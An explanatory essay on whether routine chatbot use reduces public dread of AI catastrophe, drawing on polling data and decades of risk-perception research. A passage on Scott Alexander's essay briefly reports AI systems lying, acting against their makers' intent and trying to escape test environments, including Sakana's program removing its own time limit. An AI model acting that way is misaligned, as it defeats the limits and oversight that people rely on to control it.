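# Does everyday chatbot use make people less afraid of AI catastrophe?

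## The claim that daily use makes AI less frightening

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Since then, a large part of the public has started using chatbots to look things up, do office work and have fun. Over the same period, many leading AI scientists have warned that more advanced systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning that AI kills a large part of humanity, drives it extinct, or permanently escapes human control.

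The habituation claim is the hypothesis that routine chatbot use lowers people's dread of AI and their belief in catastrophic AI scenarios. Psychologists use "habituation" to mean the weakening of a response to a repeated, harmless stimulus. The claim also draws on decades of research in which people rated familiar and freely chosen hazards as less risky than new and imposed ones. If the claim is right, public caution about AI will decline as adoption grows, whether or not the technology becomes safer.

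### How many people use chatbots

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT use among US adults rose from 18% in 2023 to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026. In the 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 49% used a chatbot of any kind, up from 33% in the summer of 2024. About half of these users, 24% of all adults, use one every day, and 4% of adults say they use one almost constantly. Most of this use is mundane. Searching for information is the most common use, at 42% of adults, and 38% of employed adults use chatbots for work tasks, while only 4% use them for companionship.

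dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reports OpenAI's own count of 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users worldwide. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), collected OpenAI's earlier figures, which rise from 100 million weekly users in November 2023 to 800 million in October 2025. Google and Meta each claim about a billion users for their own assistants, but those are monthly figures, which include more occasional users, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*. Adding the totals would also count many people twice.

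### The links in the claim

The habituation claim has three steps. First, using an assistant makes it familiar, and it comes to feel controllable. Second, because this one product feels controllable, AI in general feels less dangerous. Third, this makes scenarios in which AI kills or overpowers humanity seem less credible. Any one of these steps can be false even if the other two are true.

It is easy to feel in control of a chatbot that waits for a question. Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) describes OpenAI's newer agents, called dots, which are always on and act without a prompt. Each has a remote computer for browsing the web, though the user still has to confirm every payment. Someone could get used to such an agent and yet feel less in control than before. People may not even notice other contact with AI. In the Pew survey, 60% of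 adults said they read the AI summaries above search results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did. A reader who doesn't know that an AI wrote a paragraph gains no familiarity with AI from reading it.

The claim looks weaker when it is extended from chatbots to AI in general. Three in ten adults told Pew Research Center that chatbots help their productivity, and 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected a positive one. These could be different people, so the figures don't show that anyone who found chatbots helpful still expected AI to harm society. The results by age are harder to reconcile with the claim. Younger adults use AI more, but 48% of those under 30 expected a negative effect on society, against 37% of those aged 50 and over. Young people might be even more pessimistic if they had never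 used a chatbot. Only 31% of all adults expected AI to be bad for them personally, and a person can be comfortable with her own use of AI but worried about other people's.

Seeing AI as less dangerous in general may not make people less afraid of catastrophe. They may decide that today's AI is harmless but regard a future, far more capable AI as a different sort of thing. *Current Attitudes Toward AI Provide Little Data Relevant to Attitudes Toward AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes roughly this view and concludes that opinions "don't change, until they do". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what a human mind can do.)

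A person whom daily use reassures can still come to think catastrophe more likely. Her estimate of its likelihood is the chance that very powerful AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. Suppose she starts at 20% for arrival and 10% for catastrophe given arrival, which makes 2% overall. After a year of daily use she is both impressed and calmer, and she moves to 60% and 5%. She now thinks powerful AI is half as likely to cause a catastrophe if it arrives, but her overall estimate has risen to 3%.

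Even if every step holds, the combined effect may be small. Suppose that a shift of one standard deviation (a measure of how spread out people's answers are) at each step moves the next by 0.4 of a standard deviation, a respectable link by the standards of psychology. Over three steps, the effect is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.064 of a standard deviation, which a survey of a few hundred people would usually miss. Use could also change beliefs by another route. Someone who watches a chatbot get a simple sum wrong may stop believing in an AI takeover without feeling any more in control. So a lower belief in catastrophe among users would not by itself show that familiarity had produced it.

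### Dread, judged likelihood and priority

A poll about "concern" might measure at least three things. Dread is how much the prospect of AI catastrophe frightens a person, judged likelihood is how probable she thinks it is, and priority is how high she ranks it against other issues.

Suppose a bookkeeper named Marta begins using ChatGPT every day. At first she rates her fear of an AI catastrophe at 7 out of 10, gives it a 10% chance of happening this century, and ranks AI ninth on a list of ten national problems. A year later her fear has fallen to 2. She still puts the chance at 10%, because she has seen no argument that would change her estimate. She now ranks AI third, because her employer has started replacing bookkeepers with software. A pollster who asked only about fear would report that using ChatGPT had calmed her. One who asked for a probability would report no change, and one who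 asked about national problems would report growing alarm.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a split like Marta's in himself in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). He found the argument for AI risk strong enough to take seriously, but for years it felt abstract to him, and he met many others in the field who were convinced by the argument but still expected normality at a gut level. If that can happen to people who work on the subject, we can't infer much about what people believe from how little dread they feel.

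The habituation claim is about how much people dread an AI catastrophe and how likely they think it is. A drop in the priority they give it would not confirm the claim, since voters can rank AI lower simply because rents have gone up. A question like Pew's on AI's effect on society doesn't measure dread, judged likelihood or priority for catastrophe in particular, because a respondent who answers "negative" may be thinking of jobs or privacy.

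### Who has made the claim

The polling company Gallup came close to making this claim in *AI: Major Threat or Just the Next Tech Thing?* (2025). It found that daily users of generative AI (programs that produce text, images and the like) were about twice as likely as people who never use it to call AI just another technological advance, and suggested that "as usage expands, acceptance may follow". Gallup was right to say "may". People also accept many things that frighten them, so acceptance is a looser notion than dread or how likely people think a catastrophe is.

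Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described something similar that June in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He wrote that people had got over their initial shock at AI and would keep doing so, as "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", meaning the least that anyone expects. He describes amazement fading but doesn't say that fear of catastrophe fades with it, and the same essay lists safety problems that remain to be solved. The newsletter Faster, Please!, in *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, read the essay as an attempt to calm people by making radical change feel incremental. If so, the essay is better evidence of how Altman wanted the public to feel than of how using AI affects people. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objected that people are used to AI mainly in the sense that they are busy and ignore most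 of it. Ignoring AI in this way would be closer to giving it low priority than to having little fear of it.

Scott Alexander's 2024 essay *Sakana, Strawberry, and Scary AI*, published on Astral Codex Ten, goes further than either. In 2010, he recalls, it was easy to say that a dangerous AI would lie to users, act in ways its makers never intended, and try to hack its way out of its test environment. AI systems have since done all of these in some form, but each time the details were dull. For instance, a research program from the Japanese startup Sakana removed its own time limit because its coding tool treated "out of time" as one more error to fix. Alexander fears that "nothing will ever seem scary after a real AI does it". This is the closest of the three to a claim about catastrophe, but the loss of fear he describes comes from hearing about incidents, so it could happen to someone who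 reads the news and has never used a chatbot.

Other writers expect contact with AI to make people more cautious. Carlsmith noticed that when a model like GPT-4 comes out, many people who had not been worried become much more worried after playing with it. He thinks they should have predicted this. Someone who expects the next model to frighten her already has reason to be frightened, and should adjust now. Likewise, if Marta could predict that routine use alone would lower her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 2%, she should either move to 2% today or distrust the later figure.

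*AI scares and changing public beliefs* looks at faults in released products. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved so aggressively towards some users that it set off a wave of press coverage, and the essay's author thought the episode had led some sceptics to take the dangers more seriously. *Warning shots*, from 2026, reports that its author has seen a growing number of people become concerned over more than 15 years, with the number rising very fast since the start of 2026. Both essays rely on their authors' own observations.

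Barnett (2023) recounts the clearest example of this disagreement in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*. Marius Hobbhahn imagined a future in which an engineered virus made with AI kills about a thousand people and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert (Stefan) replied that people would react quite differently, because they understand oil spills, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and more powerful every year. Barnett sides with Schubert and expects public fear of losing control to grow as capabilities visibly improve. Like the habituation claim, Schubert's reply assumes that people fear what they don't understand. The two sides disagree about whether using chatbots makes people feel they understand the hazard of AI, when the product keeps changing.

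### What different studies can show about cause

Comparing chatbot users with non-users is the easiest way to test the claim, but the results are easy to misread. If users worry less, chatbot use may have calmed them, or people who were already less worried may have been more willing to try a chatbot (a selection effect).

Selection alone can produce a large gap in worry between chatbot users and non-users. Suppose 40 of 50 people who are calm about AI start using a chatbot, along with 15 of 50 who are worried, and that using it changes nobody's mind. Then 15 of the 55 users (27%) are worried, compared with 35 of the 45 non-users (78%). The gap is about 50 percentage points, even though use had no effect. Comparing people of the same age, education and politics helps, but researchers can only adjust for traits they have measured.

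An experiment avoids selection by randomly assigning people to use a chatbot or do something else, so that the two groups are alike on average before they start. If their levels of worry later differ by more than chance would produce, the assignment caused the difference. But an experiment that lasts an hour or a few weeks may not show the effects of three years of daily use. And because half of US adults already use chatbots, people who have never used one are becoming scarce and rather unusual.

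In a repeated poll, a fresh sample answers the same question each time. This can show whether the country as a whole has become more worried, but not why, because news, elections and layoffs change over the same period as adoption. Such a poll is also poor at detecting an effect of use. ChatGPT use in the Pew series grew by 26 percentage points between 2023 and 2026. If starting to use it made new users 10 points less likely to be worried, the national figure would fall by only 2.6 points, and a year of bad news could easily outweigh that. Worry could therefore rise nationally even if use was calming new users. Average worry among users can also rise without anyone changing their mind, when more cautious people start using chatbots later than others.

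A panel study questions the same people at two or more dates. Researchers can then check whether Marta's worry fell after she began using ChatGPT, and whether it fell further than that of similar people who did not begin. Comparing her with her earlier self removes the effect of fixed traits such as temperament. The order of events also helps to reveal selection, because opening an account can't have caused a drop in worry that came before it. A panel can't rule out the effect of something else that changed at the same time. A new job, for example, might have introduced Marta to both the chatbot and colleagues who are enthusiastic about AI.

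## Why familiar and voluntary risks are judged smaller

The habituation claim relies on research that began with the question of how safe nuclear power and other new technologies need to be. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to answer it by looking at the risks people already tolerated.

*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, summarises Starr's reasoning. Starr assumed that society had found, by trial and error, a nearly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity. If so, past records show how much risk people will accept for a given benefit. He compared several common industries and activities, measuring risk in deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could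 carry about eight times the risk. At the same level of benefit, he estimated, the public accepted about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, as from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives.

Starr's estimate depends on the assumption that people accept the risks they live with. His method would count a town as accepting dirty air even if people there breathe it only because they can't close the factory. He also measured acceptance rather than fear.

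### What people said when asked directly

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues doubted Starr's assumptions, so they asked people directly. For a study published in 1978, they recruited 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, and had them judge 30 activities and technologies, from food colouring and bicycles to handguns and nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013, keeping the tasks as close to the original as they could.

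Some participants judged how likely each item was to cause death, and others judged its benefits to society. They ranked the 30 items, gave the lowest a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice as risky or twice as beneficial. Everyone then said whether each risk was acceptable, too high, or low enough that it could safely rise. Finally, they rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

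- whether people take on the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- how far a person's own skill or diligence can prevent death
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it at a gut level
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

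This is the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on scales like these and then look for the dimensions that underlie the ratings.

In the 1978 data, people did not, on the whole, judge familiar, voluntary and controllable hazards to be less risky. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, perceived risk had correlations of only 0.08 with voluntariness, −0.04 with control and 0.05 with newness. Its correlation with dread was 0.64, and it was just as strongly related to how likely a mishap was to be fatal. In 2013, participants rated smoking among the most voluntary of the 30 hazards and thought that smokers knew the dangers very well, yet they rated only handguns and nuclear power as clearly riskier.

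Familiarity and voluntariness seem to affect how much risk people will accept more than how large they judge the risk to be. According to Slovic and colleagues, questionnaire studies supported Starr's view that people tolerate more risk from beneficial activities. But the studies also found that acceptance depended on familiarity, control, knowledge, fairness and the potential for catastrophe, not only on voluntariness. The popular version of the theory, in which familiar and chosen hazards simply look less dangerous, does not distinguish accepting a risk from perceiving it as small.

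### How ratings become a map of hazards

The nine scales overlap a great deal. For example, hazards that people rate as voluntary also tend to get high ratings for control. Factor analysis is a statistical method that replaces overlapping scales with a few combined ones.

The researchers average each hazard's ratings across all participants, then calculate how many standard deviations that average is from the mean for all hazards. In 2013, nuclear power scored 5.28 for dread. The mean for all 30 hazards was 2.84 and the standard deviation was 0.92, so nuclear power was (5.28 − 2.84) / 0.92, or about 2.7, standard deviations above the mean.

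Next, researchers compute the weighted combination of the nine scales that accounts for as much of the variation between hazards as possible. They then compute a second combination, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. Each scale's correlation with a combination is called its loading, and researchers name the combination after the scales with large loadings. To place a hazard on the map, they multiply its nine standardised ratings by the loadings, add the results, and rescale the total so that one unit is one standard deviation.

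The table applies this procedure to three hazards, using the average ratings and loadings that Fox-Glassman and Weber published.

| Rating from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles | Home appliances | Mean of 30 hazards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 | 2.99 | 2.85 |
| Delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 | 3.84 | 3.59 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 3.59 | 2.14 | 3.85 | 2.99 |
| Unknown to science | 2.47 | 2.15 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
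| Controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 | 5.03 | 4.32 |
| Old | 3.73 | 5.70 | 5.26 | 5.33 |
| Catastrophic | 5.97 | 4.10 | 2.44 | 3.19 |
| Dreaded | 5.28 | 2.56 | 1.78 | 2.84 |
| Fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 | 2.88 | 4.16 |
| **Position on the map, in standard deviations** | | | | |
| Unknown risk | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Dread risk | 2.9 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0 |
| **Perceived risk (least risky item = 10)** | 64 | 50 | 19 | 35 |

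Nuclear power and home appliances have the same score for unknown risk, even though most people use appliances every day. Participants thought appliance users had only a vague idea of the risks. The two technologies are almost four standard deviations apart on dread risk, and people judged nuclear power far more dangerous.

### Where familiarity, voluntariness and control fall

The two dimensions had a standard form by 1987, when Slovic summarised the field. Dread risk covers hazards that feel frightening, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, that are likely to be fatal, and whose risks and benefits fall on different people. Unknown risk covers hazards that feel new, unobservable, slow to cause harm, or poorly understood by science and the people exposed.

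The results of the original study divide less neatly. The next table gives the loadings from 1978 and 2013, with signs set so that a positive number means the named quality increases with the dimension.

| Quality of the hazard | Unknown risk, 1978 | Dread risk, 1978 | Unknown risk, 2013 | Dread risk, 2013 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| New | 0.87 | −0.14 | 0.88 | 0.31 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
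| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Uncontrollable | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.88 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |

Familiarity, whether it means that a hazard is old or well known, belongs mainly to unknown risk in both years. By 2013, control had moved from unknown risk to dread risk, and voluntariness was split between them. Other studies by Slovic's group in the 1980s had already put both under dread risk. Across the 30 hazards in 2013, those rated more controllable were dreaded less (a correlation of −0.70), while newer hazards were dreaded only slightly more (a correlation of 0.19, which could easily be chance).

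Slovic and colleagues found that dread risk predicted laypeople's fears better than unknown risk did. The higher a hazard's dread risk, the more dangerous people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. In the 2013 data, people even gave better-understood hazards higher risk scores at a given level of dread. If using a chatbot makes AI more familiar without making people feel more in control, these results give little reason to expect their dread to fall.

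There is some evidence for the older view. When Fox-Glassman and Weber put all nine scales into one equation, newer and less voluntary hazards did get higher risk scores. But so did more controllable hazards, the opposite of what the theory predicts. With nine overlapping scales and only 30 hazards, an equation like this can easily give strange weights, so it would be unwise to rely on any one of them.

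### Thirty-five years of getting used to things

Because the 1978 and 2013 studies used the same list of 30 hazards, comparing them gives a rough idea of how perceptions change as hazards age. On average, participants in 2013 rated the hazards as older, better known, more voluntary and more controllable than participants in 1978 had. Ratings of newness shifted most, by almost one point on the seven-point scale. Average dread was almost unchanged, at 2.85 in 1978 and 2.84 in 2013.

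Acceptance did rise. In 1978, participants said a hazard should be safer in 50% of their judgments and called its current level of risk acceptable in 40%. By 2013, the figures were 26% and 66%. Gallup's suggestion that acceptance of AI may follow usage would fit this pattern, but acceptance can evidently rise without average dread falling.

Nuclear power is the most striking case. In 1978 it was an outlier on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth out of 30 on unknown risk, but people still dreaded it more than anything else on the list and ranked it second for overall danger. *Facts vs. Fears*, a 1980 chapter by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, suggests one reason is that people associate reactors with nuclear weapons. *Rating the Risks* points to another reason, which is how many deaths people expect from a disaster. Almost 40% of its participants estimated that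 nuclear power would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and more than a quarter said at least 100,000. An official safety study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths. People who have a disastrous year in mind can accept that reactors run safely on most days and still be just as afraid.

Ratings of other hazards changed differently. Commercial aviation became both less dreaded and better understood, which may be because millions of people had grown used to flying or because flying had become much safer. Vaccination had also become safer and is among the most routine medical procedures, yet its ratings rose on both dread risk and unknown risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber attribute this to a loud public argument about vaccines.

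This evidence can't settle the matter, because each study had fewer than a hundred participants and the studies drew on different populations. For that reason, Fox-Glassman and Weber treat the shifts of individual hazards between studies as rough impressions.

Familiarity and dread may also separate so cleanly in the older maps of risk partly because of which hazards were chosen. In *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024) collected ratings of 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, on the same nine scales. They found one large dimension that resembled dread, and a second that explained only slightly more of the variation in ratings than the third, fourth or fifth. Newness and lack of knowledge were tied to the dread-like dimension at least as closely as to the second. On this much longer list, unfamiliar hazards tend to be more frightening,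 which fits the habituation claim better than the older maps do.

### Small accidents as signals

The serious reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 killed nobody at the time, and Slovic and colleagues expected few if any later deaths from cancer. But it led to stricter regulation, higher construction costs and less use of reactors around the world. A model that weighs accidents only by deaths could not have predicted this. Slovic argues that an accident can act as a signal. If it shows that a hazard is poorly understood, people conclude that worse may be coming, and they react to that prospect as well as to the accident itself.

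His group tested the idea in two small studies. In one, 21 women rated ten imaginary accidents. Some accidents, such as a bus skidding on ice, gave them little new information. Others were signs of a wider problem, such as a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model, a flaw that would threaten everyone who drove one. The women's ratings of suffering and grief depended on how many people had died. Their ratings of how worried they would be, and of how much effort should go into preventing a repeat, depended on how informative the accident was, and the death toll made no difference.

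In the other study, 78 students rated 30 hazards on how much an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning. The ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined.

Here, for once, unknown risk is the stronger of the two, so familiarity may have a real effect. Someone who feels she understands chatbots might dismiss an incident that would alarm someone who has never used one, even if both dread an AI catastrophe equally. If so, Bing Chat's aggressive replies in 2023 would have frightened non-users most. The opposite is also possible, because a regular user who thought she knew what the product could do has to revise her view more when it does something strange.

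People can also draw opposite lessons from the same accident. Slovic and colleagues note in *Facts vs. Fears* that some people took Three Mile Island as proof that a catastrophic meltdown was possible, while others took it as confirmation that the safety systems worked.

### From comparing hazards to following one person

Almost all of these findings compare one hazard with another. Researchers compare the average ratings for skiing with those for food preservatives, for example. The habituation claim is about one person gaining experience of a single hazard. Skiing also differs from food preservatives in many ways besides being voluntary. To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would need something like a keen skier who is drafted into a mountain regiment and ordered to ski the same slopes.

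Averaging also makes the relationships look stronger than they are for individuals. Suppose that each rating combines a part that all participants share with a personal part that has three times the variance. Suppose also that the shared parts of dread and perceived risk agree perfectly across hazards, while the personal parts are unrelated. If 75 people rate each hazard, the personal parts nearly cancel out in the averages, so average dread and average perceived risk have a correlation of 0.96 across hazards. Among the people rating any single hazard, however, the correlation between dread and perceived risk is zero. Hussain and colleagues report that the nine scales explain 82% of the variation in perceived risk, but this is variation in average ratings between hazards. We can learn little from it about why one person fears AI more than another does.

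Slovic and colleagues checked this in their own data, using 95 laypeople's ratings of the usual 30 hazards. They looked at each hazard separately to see whether, for example, people who thought nuclear power was newer or less voluntary also thought it riskier. Voluntariness, control, newness, delay and the two knowledge scales had essentially no relation to perceived risk. Of the 180 correlations (six scales for each of 30 hazards), only one was larger than 0.30. People thought pesticides somewhat riskier if they saw exposure as involuntary. The scales related to dread were more strongly correlated with perceived risk. Taking a correlation of 0.20 as the cut-off, people who gave a hazard a higher dread rating also tended to think it riskier for 13 of the 30 hazards, and ratings of the likelihood of death were related to perceived risk for 22.

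The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg later made this weakness central to his criticism of the psychometric paradigm, arguing that the model explains much less about individuals than its success with averages suggests. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept part of this criticism and warn that averaged data probably make individuals' judgments look more consistent than they are.

Before Sjöberg's criticism, Slovic and colleagues had argued that weak correlations among individuals are partly a problem of measurement. People make careless mistakes when filling in hundreds of ratings, and some avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. And if everyone in a sample dreads nuclear power, their dread can't explain why some of them think it riskier than others do. The remedy is to recruit people who really disagree. A team led by Gardner did this in 1982 with 367 respondents, including environmental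 activists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, and found many of the familiar relationships among individuals judging nuclear power.

That reply is fair for dread but less convincing for familiarity and control, since the same careless mistakes affected every scale, and dread still showed up in the results when newness and control did not. Slovic and colleagues claimed only "modest support" for applying the theory to individuals.

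Even a perfect study of differences between people wouldn't show how one person changes over time, because differences that were there from the start can hide a calming effect or look like one. Suppose Marta, the bookkeeper, rates her familiarity with AI at 2 out of 10 and her fear at 4. Her colleague worries about AI and reads about it constantly, so he rates his familiarity at 6 and his fear at 7. A year of chatbot use then raises both people's familiarity by two points and lowers their fear by one. Both are calmer, but a survey at the start or end of the year would show that the more familiar person is more afraid.

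The theory predicts less fear of catastrophe only if Marta's comfort with the chatbot spreads to a hazard that she has never experienced and can't opt out of. On the control scale, people rate whether they can avoid death through their own skill or diligence. Marta can reject a chatbot's bad draft, but that gives her no new way to survive a system that has escaped human control. She also chose to use ChatGPT, but she would be exposed to an AI catastrophe whether she used it or not.

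Feelings about one hazard sometimes spread to others, but it is hard to predict which ones. After someone poisoned bottles of the painkiller Tylenol, people seemed to become afraid of other over-the-counter medicines but not of food, which would have been just as easy to tamper with. The psychologists Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky suggested that such feelings spread between risks people see as similar, and found that these perceived similarities often don't match the map of dread risk and unknown risk. Medical X-rays and nuclear power both involve radiation, but patients had grown so comfortable with X-rays that they often underestimated the danger, while nuclear power was still among the most dreaded technologies surveyed.

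## How people rate AI on the same scales

Hussain and colleagues finished collecting ratings of 1,004 sources of risk on 10 October 2022, seven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their list, called the Basel Risk Norms, includes artificial intelligence, so it could serve as a baseline from before most people had tried a modern chatbot. One group of 1,506 people scored items for riskiness from −100 to 100, and another group of 2,360 rated items on the nine scales. Each person saw only part of the list, so on average about 150 people scored each item for risk and about 47 rated it on the scales.

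Participants saw only the name of each hazard, in one or two words. In 2022, one person who read "artificial intelligence" may have pictured a chess program and another a killer robot. Today, many would picture ChatGPT. If AI's risk score fell in a repeat survey, people might still fear a runaway system as much as before, but no longer have it in mind when they answer.

Hussain and colleagues analysed the list as a whole rather than AI in particular. They found that a hazard's risk score correlated with measures of how common and familiar its name was. The correlations averaged 0.26 ignoring their signs, so the figure doesn't show whether familiar names go with lower risk scores. The nine scales accounted for almost none of this relationship, so asking people how new or well known a hazard is may miss part of what everyday familiarity does.

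### Unfamiliar, but not very risky

In April 2025, Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in IT, to judge seven digital hazards, including generative AI (*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). They defined generative AI for the participants and named ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples. Each person rated a hazard's overall risk from 1 to 7, then rated it on nine further items. The researchers averaged five of these items (control, voluntariness, number of people exposed, terror and fatality) into a dread score and the other four (newness, delay, and how well workers and experts know the risk) into an unknown-risk score.

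| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread risk | Unknown risk | Correlation of overall risk with dread risk | Correlation of overall risk with unknown risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Online credential theft | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Online identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
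| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Of the seven hazards, generative AI had the highest unknown-risk score by almost a full point, yet people rated only internet browsing as less risky overall. Unfamiliarity alone was not enough to make generative AI seem dangerous. It ranked low partly because four of the other six hazards are crimes or tools of crime, such as phishing, and people don't weigh the benefits of those against the risks.

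The correlations compare individuals rather than hazards. People who dreaded generative AI more also thought it riskier, but people who found it less familiar did not. With 300 participants, the true correlation between unknown risk and overall risk for generative AI probably lies between −0.16 and 0.06, so people who know AI's risks better probably don't think them much smaller. Slovic and colleagues found a similar result among 95 laypeople decades earlier. However, the unknown-risk score combines four qualities, and opposite effects of newness and delay, for example, could cancel out.

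For *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Brauner, Glawe and colleagues wrote 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from raising living standards to perceiving humans as a threat. Each of 1,100 Germans rated a random 15 of these rather than AI in general, so about 230 people rated each statement. Participants used six-point scales for how likely each statement was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and how positive or negative they felt about it overall.

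*A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) reports that participants saw more risk than benefit in AI on average. They thought AI was very risky when used in warfare, to make life-and-death decisions or to monitor private life, but useful and fairly safe when it helped with everyday tasks. So the same people could be comfortable with something like a chatbot and alarmed by other uses of AI.

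Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96% of the variation between statements in overall value, with benefit counting for more. Ratings of how likely a development was had little or no relation to ratings of how risky it was. These results compare statements rather than people, but they are a good reason to treat judged likelihood and dread separately.

### People who know AI better

People who are more familiar with AI tend to view it more favourably, but the evidence that they see more benefit is stronger than the evidence that they see less risk. In the German survey, readiness to use new technology and familiarity with AI were the personal traits that best predicted a positive view. Dolan reports that people with these traits were more likely to see benefits and less likely to see threats. Brauner and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Krieger and colleagues, in which familiarity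 and trust were associated with lower perceived risk from narrow AI (AI for specific tasks). Catastrophic scenarios usually involve much more general AI.

Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society*, found only half of this pattern. They asked 291 people, with an average age of 27, how much they knew about AI and how valuable and risky they thought it was for society. Those who said they knew more tended to see more value in it (correlation 0.23). The correlation between self-rated knowledge and perceived risk was half as strong and could have been due to chance.

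Knowing about a chatbot may also affect people differently from using it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Lee and colleagues in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to recognise its benefits. Asking people only how "familiar" they are with AI doesn't separate knowledge from use.

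*Between AI fear and digital agency* (Barisione, Rama and Marolla, 2025) names habituation as one of its proposed mechanisms. In its online survey experiment with 1,800 people, those who used social media more or had more general skill with technology tended to see less risk from generative AI. People unfamiliar with generative AI had more "epistemic fear", roughly the fear that synthetic content will make it impossible to know what is real. Seeing political content involving generative AI made participants more sensitive to its risks, especially those who knew little about AI. This fits the idea that an incident may alarm newcomers but not regular users.

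These results support the habituation claim more than any others here, but they concern misinformation and damage to democracy, not catastrophe. The experiment varied what people saw before they answered, not how familiar they were with AI, so selection could explain why familiar people saw less risk. Barisione and colleagues also warn that overconfidence may lead skilled users to underestimate the threat, while inexperienced people may overestimate it.

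Among the Italian workers, those who considered themselves more expert did not reliably dread AI less. Carbone and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their ratings of all seven hazards. Two groups rated their cybersecurity expertise similarly (4.9 and 4.6 out of 7), but one gave generative AI a dread score of 4.67 and the other 4.12. The group with more dread also thought AI's risks were better known than the other group did. Some difference in dread was inevitable because the researchers formed the groups from these ratings, but the method did not force dread to be higher in the group that thought the risks were better known. That group had only 37 people, so the result is suggestive at most.

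*Societal promises and perils of AI* (Marolla and Vezzoni, 2026) offers a way to explain such differences. In survey data from 2023, people who saw greater risks to society were more anxious about AI, and people who saw greater benefits were less anxious. Both links were stronger among people more familiar with AI.

For example, suppose that among people who know little about AI, each extra point of perceived risk adds 0.2 points of anxiety and each extra point of perceived benefit removes 0.3, and that both effects are twice as large among people who know AI well. Someone who rates the risks three points above average and the benefits at the average is 0.6 points more anxious than average if she knows little about AI, and 1.2 points more anxious if she knows it well. Someone who rates the benefits three points above average and the risks at the average is 0.9 points less anxious than average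 if she knows little about AI, and 1.8 points less anxious if she knows it well. If familiarity causes this difference, it makes people who see mostly risks more anxious and people who see mostly benefits less so.

### Which hazard becomes familiar

People choose to open a chatbot, see what it produces and can close it. An AI system in a catastrophe would affect people who had never agreed to it, could operate out of sight, and would not stop when they wanted it to. Using a chatbot could make such a system seem more voluntary, controllable or familiar, but it would not affect all three ratings equally.

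Chatbot use affects ratings of voluntariness least, since Marta is exposed to an AI catastrophe whether or not she has a ChatGPT account. Even using the chatbot may come to feel less voluntary as adoption grows. If her employer requires it, she gets the same daily practice without feeling that she chose it.

Perceived control is less clear-cut. Every assistant Marta has used has stopped when she closed the window, and she may expect future AI to do the same. That expectation could be wrong, and having it would not give her control over what the AI does.

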